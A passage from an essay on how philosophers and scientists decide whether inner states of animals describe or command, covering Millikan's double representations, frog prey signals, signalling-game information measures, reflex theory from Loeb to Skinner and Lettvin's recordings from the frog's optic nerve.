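Millikan extends the idea to people. A person's intention to go home guides their action and also describes their future, so that they can plan around it. The intention describes and directs the same thing, going home, whereas the hen's call describes food and directs a movement. Another of her examples is "We don't eat peas with our fingers", said to a child, which both describes what people do and prescribes it.

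### Does the theory make every representation double?

Millikan wants to leave room for pure descriptions and pure commands. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), argues that her theory leaves none. He illustrates it with beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. The slap comes from a mechanism in one beaver, the producer, and affects a mechanism in the others, the consumer. His argument is roughly as follows:

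1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer that both have selected functions.
2. The consumer's function is to do something that normally succeeds because a certain condition holds. For beavers that take cover, the condition is danger. This condition is the descriptive content, so every representation has some.
3. The producer's function is to help the consumer do its job, so every representation has the function of making a consumer produce some effect. If this is enough for directive content, every representation has that as well.
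4. Every representation is therefore double, and necessarily so, since this follows from what the theory takes a representation to be.

Artiga considers this unwelcome for two reasons. It rules out pure commands and pure statements of fact, and both seem to exist. It also removes what he takes to be the main attraction of double representations, that they might explain where pure commands came from.

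One reply is to restrict directive content to states that lead more or less automatically to a particular behaviour. The philosopher David Papineau has suggested something like this, and so has Millikan in later work. Artiga answers with an imaginary colony in which some beavers hide when they hear a slap, some run, some attack, some guard the burrow and some stop to think. The slap still means danger, because all these responses helped only when a predator was around. But Artiga argues that to identify danger as the common condition, we first have to specify which responses count. Those responses are then the set of effects that the slap has the function of producing, so by step 3 the slap directs them.

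I find this less convincing than the rest of the argument.

 

A state with the directive content "hide, run, attack, guard or think" hardly directs a beaver to do anything. Artiga allows that the directive content of such a state may be much less determinate, but at some point it seems better to say it has none. Millikan's own definition supports this, since she compares a directive representation to a blueprint, which guides its users to build what it shows. Her example of a pure description is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, which may help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, depending on what the person wants. Artiga's best response is that the theory still needs an objective feature that explains where directive content stops, especially if, as Millikan thinks, there is a continuum from chemical messengers to human beliefs.

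Millikan has replied that the objection rests on misunderstandings of her position, and that Artiga's summary omits central features of her theory that are incompatible with his conclusion. By 2020 the idea also had a defence that didn't depend on her theory. Whatever gives a state its content, double representations are useful for explaining how simple organisms fit their behaviour to their surroundings without inference. If teleosemantics can't accommodate them, that may be a problem for teleosemantics. But this defence narrows the idea's scope. If an animal can detach the descriptive half and use it as a premise for something else, it has two joined representations rather than one double representation. The idea then applies little or not at all to human thought, and even in simple organisms a state that plays no part in inference may be only a borderline representation.

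### What the frog's signal describes

Even if a frog's prey signal both reports and commands, it isn't obvious what it reports. Frogs snap at flies and at small pellets moved past them, and cells in the frog's eye respond to both. If the signal means "fly", the frog is mistaken about the pellet, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog is right about the pellet and just doesn't get any food.

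The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this case against theories that derive content from natural selection. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things within reach were flies, or at least edible insects. A frog that snapped at one therefore snapped at the other, and its descendants did equally well whichever way we describe its target. Fodor concluded that the history of selection leaves the content indeterminate.

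Millikan answers that the signal means "food", because she looks at what the rest of the frog needs from it. Snapping helped past frogs only when what they swallowed was nutritious, and this explains why the machinery for snapping persists. Being small and dark did not make the prey nourishing, and it didn't matter whether the insect was a fly or a beetle. Artiga gives a similar analysis of the red-backed salamander, which forages less when it smells chemicals from snakes. On the consumer-based theory, its inner signal means that a predator is near, not that a certain smell is present, because foraging less was useful only when there was a predator.

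Karen Neander preferred "small, dark, moving thing" as the content of the frog's signal. In her view, content depends on what the mechanism that produces the signal has the function of responding to, and the frog's visual system can detect size, contrast and movement but not nutritional value. She also thought this content fitted the way physiologists explain the frog's abilities. If a frog with damaged vision snaps at snails, something has gone wrong in its visual system, whereas the visual system of a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working properly. Neander's account counts only the first case as misrepresentation, which helps researchers distinguish a faulty detector from a misleading stimulus.

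Her account also has to explain why the signal describes a small, dark thing and not the pattern of light on the retina, since the visual system responds to the thing by responding to the pattern. Millikan's account avoids this problem more easily, because a pattern of light cannot feed a frog. But "food" is a poor guide to what makes a frog snap. Taken literally, it implies that frogs ignore pellets and snap at motionless dead flies, when in fact they do the opposite.

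Millikan and Neander disagree about whether a signal's causes or its uses should determine what it represents. Further experiments on frogs are unlikely to settle this, because the two can agree about every snap a frog makes, the cells involved and the frog's evolution. Neander's description is better for predicting when frogs snap, while Millikan's better explains why snapping is worth the effort.

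What the signal commands is just as uncertain as what it reports, although philosophers have discussed it less. The command could be "flick out your tongue", "catch the thing in front of you" or "get food". A frog that catches an inedible pellet fulfils the first two but not the third.

### When the two labels carry the same information

Signalling games make it possible to state exactly when a description and a command come apart. In these games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender responds to the state of the world by producing a signal, and a receiver responds to the signal by acting. Both can be parts of one animal. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measured how much information a signal carries about the act as well as about the state. On average, a signal $S$ carries this much information about some other variable $X$:

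$$I(S;X) = \sum_{s,x} p(s,x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,x)}{p(s)\,p(x)}$$

The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose that food is present half the time, that an inner signal occurs exactly when food is present, and that the animal snaps exactly when the signal occurs. Signal and food are both present with probability ½ and both absent with probability ½. In each case the fraction in the formula is ½ divided by ¼, or 2, and its logarithm is 1, so the signal carries 1 bit about food. By the same calculation, it also carries 1 bit about snapping. No measurement of the animal in these conditions could favour reading the signal as "food is here" over "snap", or the reverse.

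Now suppose that the animal snaps only if it is also hungry, which it is half the time, whether or not food is present. The signal still carries 1 bit about food. But signal and snap now occur together only a quarter of the time, the signal occurs without a snap another quarter, and neither occurs the remaining half. The sum becomes

$$\tfrac14\log_2 2 + \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac43 \approx 0.31$$

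The signal is now a much better guide to the food than to the act, which favours the descriptive label.

The reverse case has two causes and one act. A fish might have an inner signal that occurs when a shadow passes overhead or when the water shakes. Each happens a quarter of the time, and they never happen together. The fish turns away whenever the signal occurs. The signal carries 1 bit of information about the turn but only 0.31 bits about the shadow and 0.31 bits about the shaking, which favours the directive label.

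| Arrangement | Bits about each stimulus | Bits about the act |
|---|---|---|
| One cause, one act | 1 | 1 |
| One cause, but the act also requires hunger | 1 | 0.31 |
| Either of two causes, one act | 0.31 | 1 |

To separate the labels, a researcher should look for a second cause or a second use of the state. If the animal in the second row were hungry 95 percent of the time, the signal would carry roughly 0.85 bits about snapping, and if the animal were always hungry, the difference would vanish. Someone who studies only hungry frogs could therefore easily miss the difference. The same test applies to a language model, where a researcher can check whether a state that marks a request as harmful affects anything besides refusal.

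The test is not decisive, because one can always redescribe the cause or the act. The fish's signal carries a full bit about whether there is "a shadow or shaking". If both are signs of a predator, "danger" is a natural name for this condition, and the signal describes it well. If a shadow means a heron and shaking means a wave that could strand the fish, the two have little in common except that turning away helps, and "turn away" is a better summary. The hungry animal's signal likewise carries a full bit about whether the animal is set to snap if hungry. Artiga describes a rat that presses a lever only when a light is on and it is hungry, and he reports that Millikan would still count its representation of the light as both a report and a command, because the connection is automatic. Dependence on hunger alone is therefore weak evidence against calling a signal a command. The evidence would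 be much stronger if the animal also used the signal to remember the place or call its companions, since no single instruction would cover all of these uses.

By this test, CheY-P in *E. coli* looks more like a command, since many chemicals affect it and it acts only on the motors. Calling it a report instead requires arguing that "improving" is as natural a grouping as "danger". A state with several causes and several effects, such as thirst, fits neither pattern.

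### Relays and triggers

Philosophers who study signalling games often say that a signal is more of a command the more tightly it determines behaviour. Simon Huttegger proposed in 2007 that a signal is imperative if the receiver always acts on it in the same way, and indicative if the receiver can deliberate. Kevin Zollman has also linked directive content to a tight connection with behaviour. But Ward (2026) points out in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that these proposals classify signals that already count as representations. The frog's prey signal may not be a representation, in which case it neither describes nor directs anything.

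The philosopher William Ramsey pressed this doubt in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He argued that before asking what a state represents, we need to know what it does that makes it a representation. Many scientists say that a cell represents whatever reliably activates it. Ramsey calls states like this receptors and thinks reliable activation isn't enough to make them representations. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, for example, but few people would say that its function is to represent them. If reliable activation were enough, the claim that thinking involves representations would amount to the "remarkably boring thesis" that it involves states with specific triggers. Ramsey regards receptors as relay switches, so on his view the frog's cells pass activity from the eye toward the muscles, much as a doorbell button passes current to a bell.

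Ward lists several philosophers who think Ramsey dismisses detectors too quickly, including Robert Rupert, who thinks that a detector can be a genuine representation when it belongs to a cognitive system. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) offers a different defence. Saying that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge gives neuroscientists a convenient way to justify concentrating on the edge and ignoring the many events in the eye and brain between the edge and the cell's activity. This explains why the word "represents" is useful, but the cell may still be only a relay.

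Ward extends Ramsey's worry to commands. She calls a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour a trigger, and argues that triggers are not representations. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen, but it would be odd to say they command the blood to do so. In her view, a motor neuron in the spine makes the muscle contract when it fires, but does not represent the command "contract muscle!" The motor neurons in the knee jerk would be triggers in this sense.

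Ward counts a directive state as a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements, can lead to a grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions, so it helps explain how the monkey grasps things when circumstances vary. A state that always led to the same grip would still meet this requirement if it would lead to another grip after the monkey lost a finger. The state must also make a specific contribution to the outcome, which excludes states that only help the animal keep its balance while it throws or grasps.

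The philosopher Carolyn Price, on one reading, proposed earlier that a state has directive content if the movements it causes serve different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that a bacterium could meet this condition however simple its internal machinery, since its flagellum may move it toward food on one occasion and away from danger on another. Under Ward's own stricter requirement, CheY-P in *E. coli* is probably a trigger, because it affects where the cell goes only by changing how the motors turn.

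Ward's requirement of a loose connection is mostly compatible with the signalling theorists' requirement of a tight one if we separate the outcome from the movements that produce it. Suppose a premotor state occurs half the time and always leads to a grasp, with one of two equally likely grips depending on the object. The state carries 1 bit about whether the monkey grasps and 0.31 bits about whether it uses a particular grip, so it is tightly connected to the outcome but loosely connected to the movement. Ward classifies the bee's dance as directive because bees have to fly differently in different winds to reach the same place. The hen's call would presumably qualify too, if chicks can run around an obstacle to reach her. For the frog, the answer depends on whether the same state can make it turn, approach or snap, according to where the prey is.

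Ward has difficulty specifying when two behaviours are different. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a motor neuron releases its chemical signal at many points on a muscle. If these count as different behaviours, the heart and the motor neuron are representations after all. Ward suggests that the researcher's purposes might settle which differences matter, or that two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. She recognises that the first reply makes representation depend on what someone wants to explain, and that the second could be circular. Her account also implies that neuroscientists often speak of motor commands where there are only triggers, which she regards as a strength.

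A more general challenge is to say what calling a state a representation adds to an explanation. To show that some brain activity represents faces, researchers may show that it responds to faces and little else, stays the same when lighting or position changes, and can be used by other processes. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise an argument by John Krakauer and Ramsey (2026) that recent attempts to set standards for such evidence overstate the benefits of positing neural representations. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that causal mediators, states that simply carry an effect from one stage to the next, can explain and predict just as much. They think a stronger case should depend, for instance, on how higher-level computations use the state. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint, also rejects the usual evidence from cells that respond reliably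 to certain stimuli, but accepts representations at higher levels of analysis.

A causal-mediator explanation of the frog's snap would be that small moving spots excite certain cells, which in turn help to excite the muscles of the tongue. This explanation predicts snaps at pellets at least as well as any description that mentions prey. It doesn't imply that these snaps are mistakes, but a selected function is enough to say that something has gone wrong, without the word "representation". For example, a heart that beats without moving any blood has failed to perform its function, even though it never represented anything.

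## Experiments on the behaviour of whole animals

Long before anyone could record from single nerve cells in a working animal, researchers tried to infer what went on inside it by changing its surroundings and watching what it did. In the early twentieth century, many of them hoped to explain behaviour with a list of stimuli and the response to each. They thought complex behaviour consisted of simple reflexes joined together, and so could be explained without perceptions or motives.

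### Loeb's forced movements and Jennings's trial and error

The physiologist Jacques Loeb was one of the most ambitious supporters of this idea. *Reflex theory, cautionary tale* (Chirimuuta, 2021) quotes his 1900 definition of a reflex, in which a change travels from a sensory nerve to the central nervous system and back out to a muscle. The knee jerk fits this definition. Loeb's examples were the eyelid that closes when something comes near and the pupil that narrows in bright light, but he wanted to explain the movements of whole animals in the same terms.

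For example, an insect can head for a lamp without being curious about it. In Loeb's account, light from the left makes the muscles on that side more active, which turns the insect left. Once it faces the lamp, both eyes receive the same amount of light, so it goes straight ahead. Loeb called such movements tropisms, or forced movements. According to *Physical Interpretation Of Phototropism*, the same account covers animals that avoid light, if light makes the muscles on the lit side less active. Removing or covering one of an insect's eyes tests the account, because the eyes can then never receive equal light and the insect should move in circles. Many insects do, although some straighten their course with practice, which the simple version of the theory doesn't explain.

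The zoologist Herbert Jennings doubted that single-celled animals worked this way. In a series of papers that began in 1904, Jennings set out to check whether their reactions fitted the tropism scheme, starting with heat and cold. He is best known for his work on *Paramecium*, which swims in a spiral by beating the tiny hairs, or cilia, that cover it. The cilia also draw a cone of water toward its mouth from in front, as one can see by putting a cloud of ink in its way. It therefore samples the water ahead before it gets there. If a sample is too hot or too salty, the animal does the following, which Jennings called the avoiding reaction:

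1. It reverses its cilia and backs away, which also drives off the offending water.
2. It swings its front end around in a circle, so that it samples the water in one direction after another.
3. When a sample no longer contains the stimulus, it swims forward in that direction. If it runs into trouble again, it repeats the whole reaction.

Two of Jennings's findings are hard to reconcile with Loeb's account. When *Paramecium* turns, it always turns toward the side away from its mouth. It did so even when Jennings touched that side with a fine glass point, and so turned toward the glass. Loeb's theory requires the direction of the turn to depend on which side the stimulus reaches. Jennings also dropped animals straight into weak salt solution. They gave the avoiding reaction, and after a while they swam normally. The salt was equally strong on every side of the body, so the change from water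 to salt must have caused the reaction.

The direction of the temperature change also mattered. Animals kept at 30 degrees reacted when they reached warmer water but not cooler water, while those kept at 20 degrees reacted only to cooler water.

This is good evidence against tropisms in *Paramecium*, but not in insects. It also doesn't establish that "trial and error" is the right label. *Differential Sensitiveness Species Memory And Simulation Of Death* describes the same advances, turns and recoils as "simple automatic responses", and adds that Jennings saw in them a sort of apprenticeship. The two sides could agree about every movement. An animal that swings around until a stimulus stops will find a way out whether or not it is trying anything, so the avoiding reaction alone can't show which label is right.

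Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled animal that lives attached to a surface, are harder to describe with a pure list of stimuli and responses. When he let a cloud of red carmine particles drift into its feeding current, the animal did nothing at first. Then it bent to one side. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia to throw them off, and if that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the carmine again, it contracted at once, without the earlier steps. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away. Joseph Dexter and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with plastic beads and saw the same behaviours, mostly in that order, although individual cells varied a good deal.

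The carmine was the same throughout, so something inside the animal must have changed. Staddon, in *Operant Behavior*, considers three explanations. Each behaviour could trigger the next after enough repetitions. A clock could start when the carmine arrives and bring in more drastic behaviours as time passes. Or each behaviour could have its own threshold, low for bending and high for breaking loose, which rises as the animal repeats that behaviour until the next one takes over. Staddon thinks the first is unlikely, because *Stentor* sometimes reverses its cilia before it has bent. Choosing between the other two would require knowing how *Stentor* responds to sudden or alternating changes in concentration. All three fit the same functional description, in which *Stentor* begins with defences that take little effort and moves to more demanding ones as the danger lasts.

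### Comparison over time in bacteria

A bacterium is much smaller than *Paramecium*, so it has an even harder time comparing conditions at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, began by calculating how hard. Suppose the concentration of an attractant rises exponentially with distance:

$$c(x) = c_0\,e^{x/L}$$

Over a short distance $d$, the concentration then changes by a fraction of about $d/L$. Bacteria respond strongly when $L$ is 20 millimetres. At that value, the concentration differs by one part in 10,000 between the front and back of a cell two thousandths of a millimetre long. At low concentrations, only about 60 attractant molecules would be near each end. Random motion would make that number vary by about $\sqrt{60}$, or roughly 8, far more than the difference the cell would have to detect.

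A bacterium could detect a gradient by comparing the concentrations at its two ends, or by comparing the current concentration with the one a little earlier. These explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary gradient, because a cell swimming toward more attractant also has more of it at its front. Macnab and Koshland separated them by removing the gradient. They pumped *Salmonella* and a second liquid through a narrow tube containing two twisted wires, which mixed them in about 0.2 seconds, and began watching about half a second after the flow stopped. By then the attractant, serine, was at the same concentration everywhere. A cell that compared its two ends should therefore swim normally, while one that compared present and past concentrations should behave as if it were still swimming up or down a gradient.

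When the serine concentration had risen from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam in unusually smooth, straight lines, and after some such increases they took up to five minutes to return to normal. When it had fallen from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and changed direction erratically for about 12 seconds. Cells that went through the mixer without a change in serine swam normally, so turbulence in the mixer did not cause these responses. Cells kept at a constant concentration also swam normally, at about 28 micrometres per second both without serine and at a high concentration. Two observers judged 15 trials without knowing which change the cells had undergone, and both identified the change correctly every time.

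So the stimulus can only be described by referring to the earlier concentration as well as the current one. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary "memory". They calculated that if it lasted a minute, a cell could compare points about two millimetres apart, where the concentrations would differ by one part in 10. HTYP gives a much shorter distance of 20 to 100 body lengths, but comparing concentrations that far apart is still far easier than comparing them at the two ends of a cell.

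The experiment didn't show what the memory consisted of. Macnab and Koshland suggested a pair of enzymes, one that responds quickly to the attractant and one that responds slowly, but they pointed out that the two roles could be reversed. Biologists have since traced the memory to the slow resetting of the receptors. Macnab and Koshland also thought it misleading to call the tumbling an "avoidance response", as others had, because a tumbling cell takes up a new direction at random rather than turning away from anything in particular.

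### Triggers and guidance in the goose

A stimulus can start a behaviour without controlling how it continues. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen showed this in 1938 with greylag geese. When an egg lies just outside the nest, the goose stretches out her neck, places her bill beyond the egg and pulls the egg toward her. As she pulls, she moves her bill from side to side, which keeps the egg from rolling away.

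If the experimenters took the egg away after the goose had started retrieving it, she usually kept drawing her bill all the way back to the nest, but the side-to-side movements stopped. These movements also largely disappeared when she retrieved a cylinder, which rolls straight and needs no correction. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the behaviour has two components: a pull that the egg triggers but that then runs to completion without it, and sideways corrections that need the egg throughout because they respond to the way it rolls against the bill.

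When the egg is taken away, the goose still completes the pull, although it can no longer retrieve anything. This shows that she controls the two components of the movement differently. Someone who saw only successful retrievals would probably think that the egg guided the whole movement, since a single label such as "getting the egg back" would fit everything she did.

The goose may still have a goal. After settling back on her nest, she may notice an egg still outside and start again, so her behaviour over several minutes can be more flexible than a single pull. The pull may also need some feedback. The experimenters removed the feel of the egg but not the sensations from the goose's own neck, which might still help to control the movement.

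### The digger wasp's reputation for rigidity

Cognitive scientists have often told a story about an insect that seems even more rigid than the goose. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the story she does this every time, even when the experimenter moves the cricket forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for decades.

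*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, but he treated them as exceptions. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with one wasp of a related species, which dragged its prey straight in the fifth time they moved it. The next day it did so after four moves, and on the last day it repeated the visit seven times before doing so. The science writer Dean Wooldridge, from whom Dennett and Hofstadter took the story, left out the Peckhams' result, though he probably got the story from a popular book that described their result in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

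Later studies also gave mixed results:

| Who did the test | Wasp | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex* | Up to 40 repetitions in some colonies, two or three in another |
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | *Sphex*, one wasp | Up to seven repetitions, then the wasp pulled the prey in |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions, then the wasp pulled the prey in |
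| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 pulled the prey in sooner, 5 gave up searching, 4 stopped for other reasons |

The story has some basis, since 12 wasps in Jane Brockmann's study repeated the visit every time. But they were a minority, and repeating the visit may help a wasp get the prey into position. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps turn around inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. A wasp that skipped the trip would have to find another way to turn. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck if a wasp drags it in the wrong way.

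The same wasps can behave flexibly in other ways. Gerard Baerends found that a female *A. adriaansei* looks after several nests at once. She visits each nest without prey, and what she finds there determines how many caterpillars she brings later, sometimes as late as the next day. She must therefore remember the state of each nest, an ability that moving a caterpillar at the entrance would not reveal.

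Keijzer says that we can infer little about insects in general from the repetition, and the evidence he reviews supports him. Even if a wasp repeats the visit forty times, we can conclude only that one short sequence is rigid under one kind of interference.

### When behaviour justifies a motive

If the same stimulus can lead to different responses, a researcher will want to posit something inside the animal, such as a motive like thirst. In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller explained when this is worth doing. Withholding water from a rat, giving it dry food or injecting it with salt solution will each make it drink, press a lever faster for water and accept water with more bitter quinine in it. If each cause acts separately on each effect, there are nine links to explain. If all three causes act through one inner quantity, thirst, there are only six, three leading into it and three leading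 out. Psychologists call such a quantity an intervening variable.

Connecting $m$ causes directly to $n$ effects takes $m \times n$ links, while connecting them through an intermediate variable takes $m + n$. With two causes and two effects, both counts are four, so the variable saves nothing. With three causes and one effect, the variable adds a link, making four instead of three. The swimming bacterium is roughly in this position, since many chemicals affect one kind of turn. Counting links would give no reason to posit an inner state there, yet biologists have found one. So the lack of a saving in links isn't evidence that there is no intermediate variable.

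Nor does saving links show that the variable exists. The better evidence comes from a prediction that the nine separate links don't make. In the simplest case, thirst $T$ is a weighted sum of the three causes $C_i$, and each effect $E_j$ is proportional to it:

$$T = a_1C_1 + a_2C_2 + a_3C_3, \qquad E_j = b_j\,T$$

A unit of cause $i$ then changes effect $j$ by $a_i b_j$, so the ratio between two effects, such as $b_1/b_2$, is the same whatever made the rat thirsty. Suppose that after a day without water, rats drink 10 millilitres and press the lever 40 times a minute. A researcher finds the dose of salt that also makes them drink 10 millilitres. If both causes act only through one variable, the rats given salt should also press about 40 times a minute. If they press only 15 times, salt must affect drinking and pressing by partly separate routes.

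Effects are rarely proportional, since a rat can press a lever only so fast. But if researchers plot lever presses against water drunk, the points from all three treatments should still lie on one curve. Researchers have to vary each cause separately rather than just observe that rats which drink more also press more, because those rats might simply be larger or more active.

In *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior* (1931), the psychologist B. F. Skinner defined a reflex only as an observed correlation between stimulus and response. Since the correlation changes with fatigue and hunger, he wrote the response as $R = f(S, A)$, where $S$ is the stimulus and $A$ is a third condition, such as the number of recent repetitions or the time since the last meal. He accepted "strong" and "weak" only as rough descriptions of a reflex as a whole. Its threshold and the size of the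 response could measure a single underlying quantity only if they changed in precisely the same way.

Different measures of the same motive sometimes give conflicting results. In 1950 Miller and two colleagues studied rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. The rats ate far more than normal when food was freely available, but they worked less hard for it and were more easily put off by quinine, so calling them simply hungrier would be wrong. Thirst is also less unified than Miller's example suggests. Rats drink water both after an injection of concentrated salt and after losing blood volume, but they avoid salty drinks in the first case and eventually seek out salt in the second. Someone who measured only the amount of water drunk could miss this difference.

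Someone who explains the behaviour by motives can reply that there are two kinds of thirst, or that the brain damage affected how the rats stopped eating and not how hungry they were. These replies are reasonable if they lead to further predictions that prove correct. But the first variable was justified because it simplified the explanation, and each added variable makes the explanation less simple. Miller's test also gives a reason not to infer a motive from a single response, such as inferring that a robot that fires at anything blue wants less blue in the world.

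### Dewey's objection and the decline of reflex theory

Miller's scheme, like Loeb's, starts with stimuli and ends with responses. In an 1896 article, the philosopher John Dewey had objected to treating these as separate events. Cognitive scientists still use the article, as Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc*. Dewey's main example is a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, burns a finger and pulls the hand back. The usual analysis divided this into two reflexes, a reach caused by the light and a withdrawal caused by the burn.

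Dewey replied that seeing the candle is already something the child does, by turning the head and moving the eyes. The child keeps looking while reaching, so sight guides the hand, and moving the hand changes what the child sees. After the burn, the child sees the flame as something that hurts. Dewey considered all this one continuous coordination, in which the stimulus is whatever sets the child a problem and the response is whatever deals with it. Stimulus and response are roles in the coordination, so one can't assign them in advance to particular events or nerves.

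Simpler organisms support, to some extent, Dewey's view that stimulus and response are not separate in ordinary life. *Paramecium* creates the current that carries samples of water to it, and a bacterium meets a rising concentration because it is swimming. In both cases, part of the stimulus results from the organism's own movement. Macnab and Koshland learned what bacteria respond to by changing the concentration themselves, so that it no longer depended on the bacteria's swimming. This suggests that separating stimulus from response can be a very useful experimental technique even if Dewey was right.

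Reflex theorists relied on such separations far more heavily. According to Chirimuuta, they treated reflexes as the "atoms" of behaviour and assumed that these stayed the same whatever else the animal was doing. To find them, the British physiologist Charles Sherrington studied animals whose brains he had disconnected or removed. Ivan Pavlov, who trained dogs to salivate at signals such as the ticking of a metronome, kept each dog in a chamber where it couldn't hear footsteps or see the experimenter.

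Even in controlled experiments, reflexes weren't very stable. Sherrington found that the area of skin from which he could make a dog scratch varied from day to day. The knee jerk changes with posture and attention. When an expected response failed to appear, reflex theorists often said that another process had inhibited it, without independent evidence of the inhibition. Pavlov explained a dog's struggles against confinement by a "freedom reflex", which does little more than rename the behaviour. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein argued that responses seemed simple and constant only because experimenters held everything else constant, and that experimenters had no good reason to regard those responses as basic.

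Sherrington had already admitted that the simple reflex was probably a "convenient" fiction, and scientists in many fields use such fictions. Chirimuuta therefore thinks that several of the criticisms fail when the aim is to control behaviour rather than understand it in nature. This was largely the aim of both Loeb and Skinner. Jennings complained that Loeb studied how animals move by using electric currents that don't occur where the animals live. The objection is strong if Loeb wanted to explain ordinary swimming, but weak if he wanted to find ways to make an animal turn.

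Chirimuuta argues that the theory fell short even as a means of control. Her main example is the work of Keller and Marian Breland, former assistants of Skinner who trained animals for commercial displays. Their methods worked well at first, but the animals' instincts kept interfering. For instance, raccoons that had learned to drop coins into a box began rubbing the coins together and wouldn't let go of them, even though this delayed their food. The Brelands concluded that trainers need to know how a species behaves in its natural surroundings.

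The Brelands' results are better evidence against Skinner's later programme than against Loeb's theory, because the Brelands rewarded actions rather than triggering reflexes with a stimulus. But both programmes assumed that results from a simplified setting would carry over to a more natural one. Chirimuuta accepts that researchers can justify a simplified picture by what it lets them do, but she warns that this success may depend on artificial conditions and not extend beyond the laboratory.

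## Recording from nerve cells and stimulating them

Behavioural experiments can show that something inside an animal has changed, but they rarely show what or where. To find out, neuroscientists mainly either record a nerve cell's electrical activity while they vary what the animal sees or feels, or make the cell fire and watch what the animal does. Recording tends to suggest the name "detector" and stimulation tends to suggest "command", as with CheY-P in the swimming bacterium. Either name could fit most cells between the eye and the muscles, because these cells both receive signals and pass them on.

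### Recordings from the frog's optic nerve

Until the 1950s, physiologists mostly tested frogs' eyes with small spots of light. They had found fibres in the optic nerve that fired when a light came on, when it went off, or both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that spots were the wrong stimulus. They compared using them to flashing lights at a weather observer to learn the words he uses for types of cloud.

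The experimenters laid a frog on a cork platform and covered it with a moist cloth, which keeps frogs still. They opened a small flap of bone so that a fine electrode could reach the optic nerve or the place in the brain where that nerve ends. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across. Small magnets held discs, strips and other objects against the inner surface, and the experimenters moved these by sliding a larger magnet over the outside. They also showed the frog things it would eat and things it would flee from.

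Nearly all the fibres fell into four types. The table gives the angular width of the area in which each type responds. A little finger held at arm's length covers about one degree.

| Fibre type | What makes it fire | Width of area | Speed of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A sharp edge that moves into the area, even after it stops | About 2° | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s |
| Convexity | A small dark object that moves into the area, even after it stops | About 7° | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s |
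| Moving edge | Any edge, but only while it moves | About 12° | About 2 m/s |
| Dimming | A drop in brightness, most of all near the centre | About 15° | About 10 m/s |

The convexity fibres interested Lettvin and colleagues most. A dark square wider than a fibre's area had no effect if it entered edge first, but produced a good response if it entered corner first. A pattern of dots moving as a whole produced little or no response, but if one dot moved relative to the others, the fibre responded as though that dot were alone. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Making the light 300 times dimmer hardly changed the responses.

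Lettvin and colleagues named each type of fibre by finding the stimulus that excited it most, and then the aspect of that stimulus that mattered when everything else varied. For the convexity fibres, this was a small dark object that enters, stops and moves about again, and they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They thought the fibres' activity was closer to perception than to sensation, because the eye extracts complicated patterns from the light before any signal reaches the brain.

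The recordings support that last claim very well, but they support the word "bug" less well, because a frog in this position doesn't try to catch anything. Lettvin and colleagues knew from watching frogs elsewhere that they leap at insect-sized things that move like insects. If frogs fled from such things, the recordings could have been the same, and "wasp alarm" would have been just as tempting a name. An insect also excites more than one type of fibre, since it has sharp edges that move. The physiologist Otto-Joachim Grüsser later found no type of fibre from the eye, in frogs or toads, that met the criterion for a detector specific to prey. The philosophers' dispute over whether the frog's signal means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing" is therefore partly about a signal that probably doesn't exist in any single fibre of the optic nerve.

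Later evidence better supports the idea that the eye itself does some of the sorting. *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* (2014) reports that some fibres leaving the eye of a young zebrafish are tuned to prey-like stimuli, and compares them to the frog's supposed bug detectors.

### Ewert's toads

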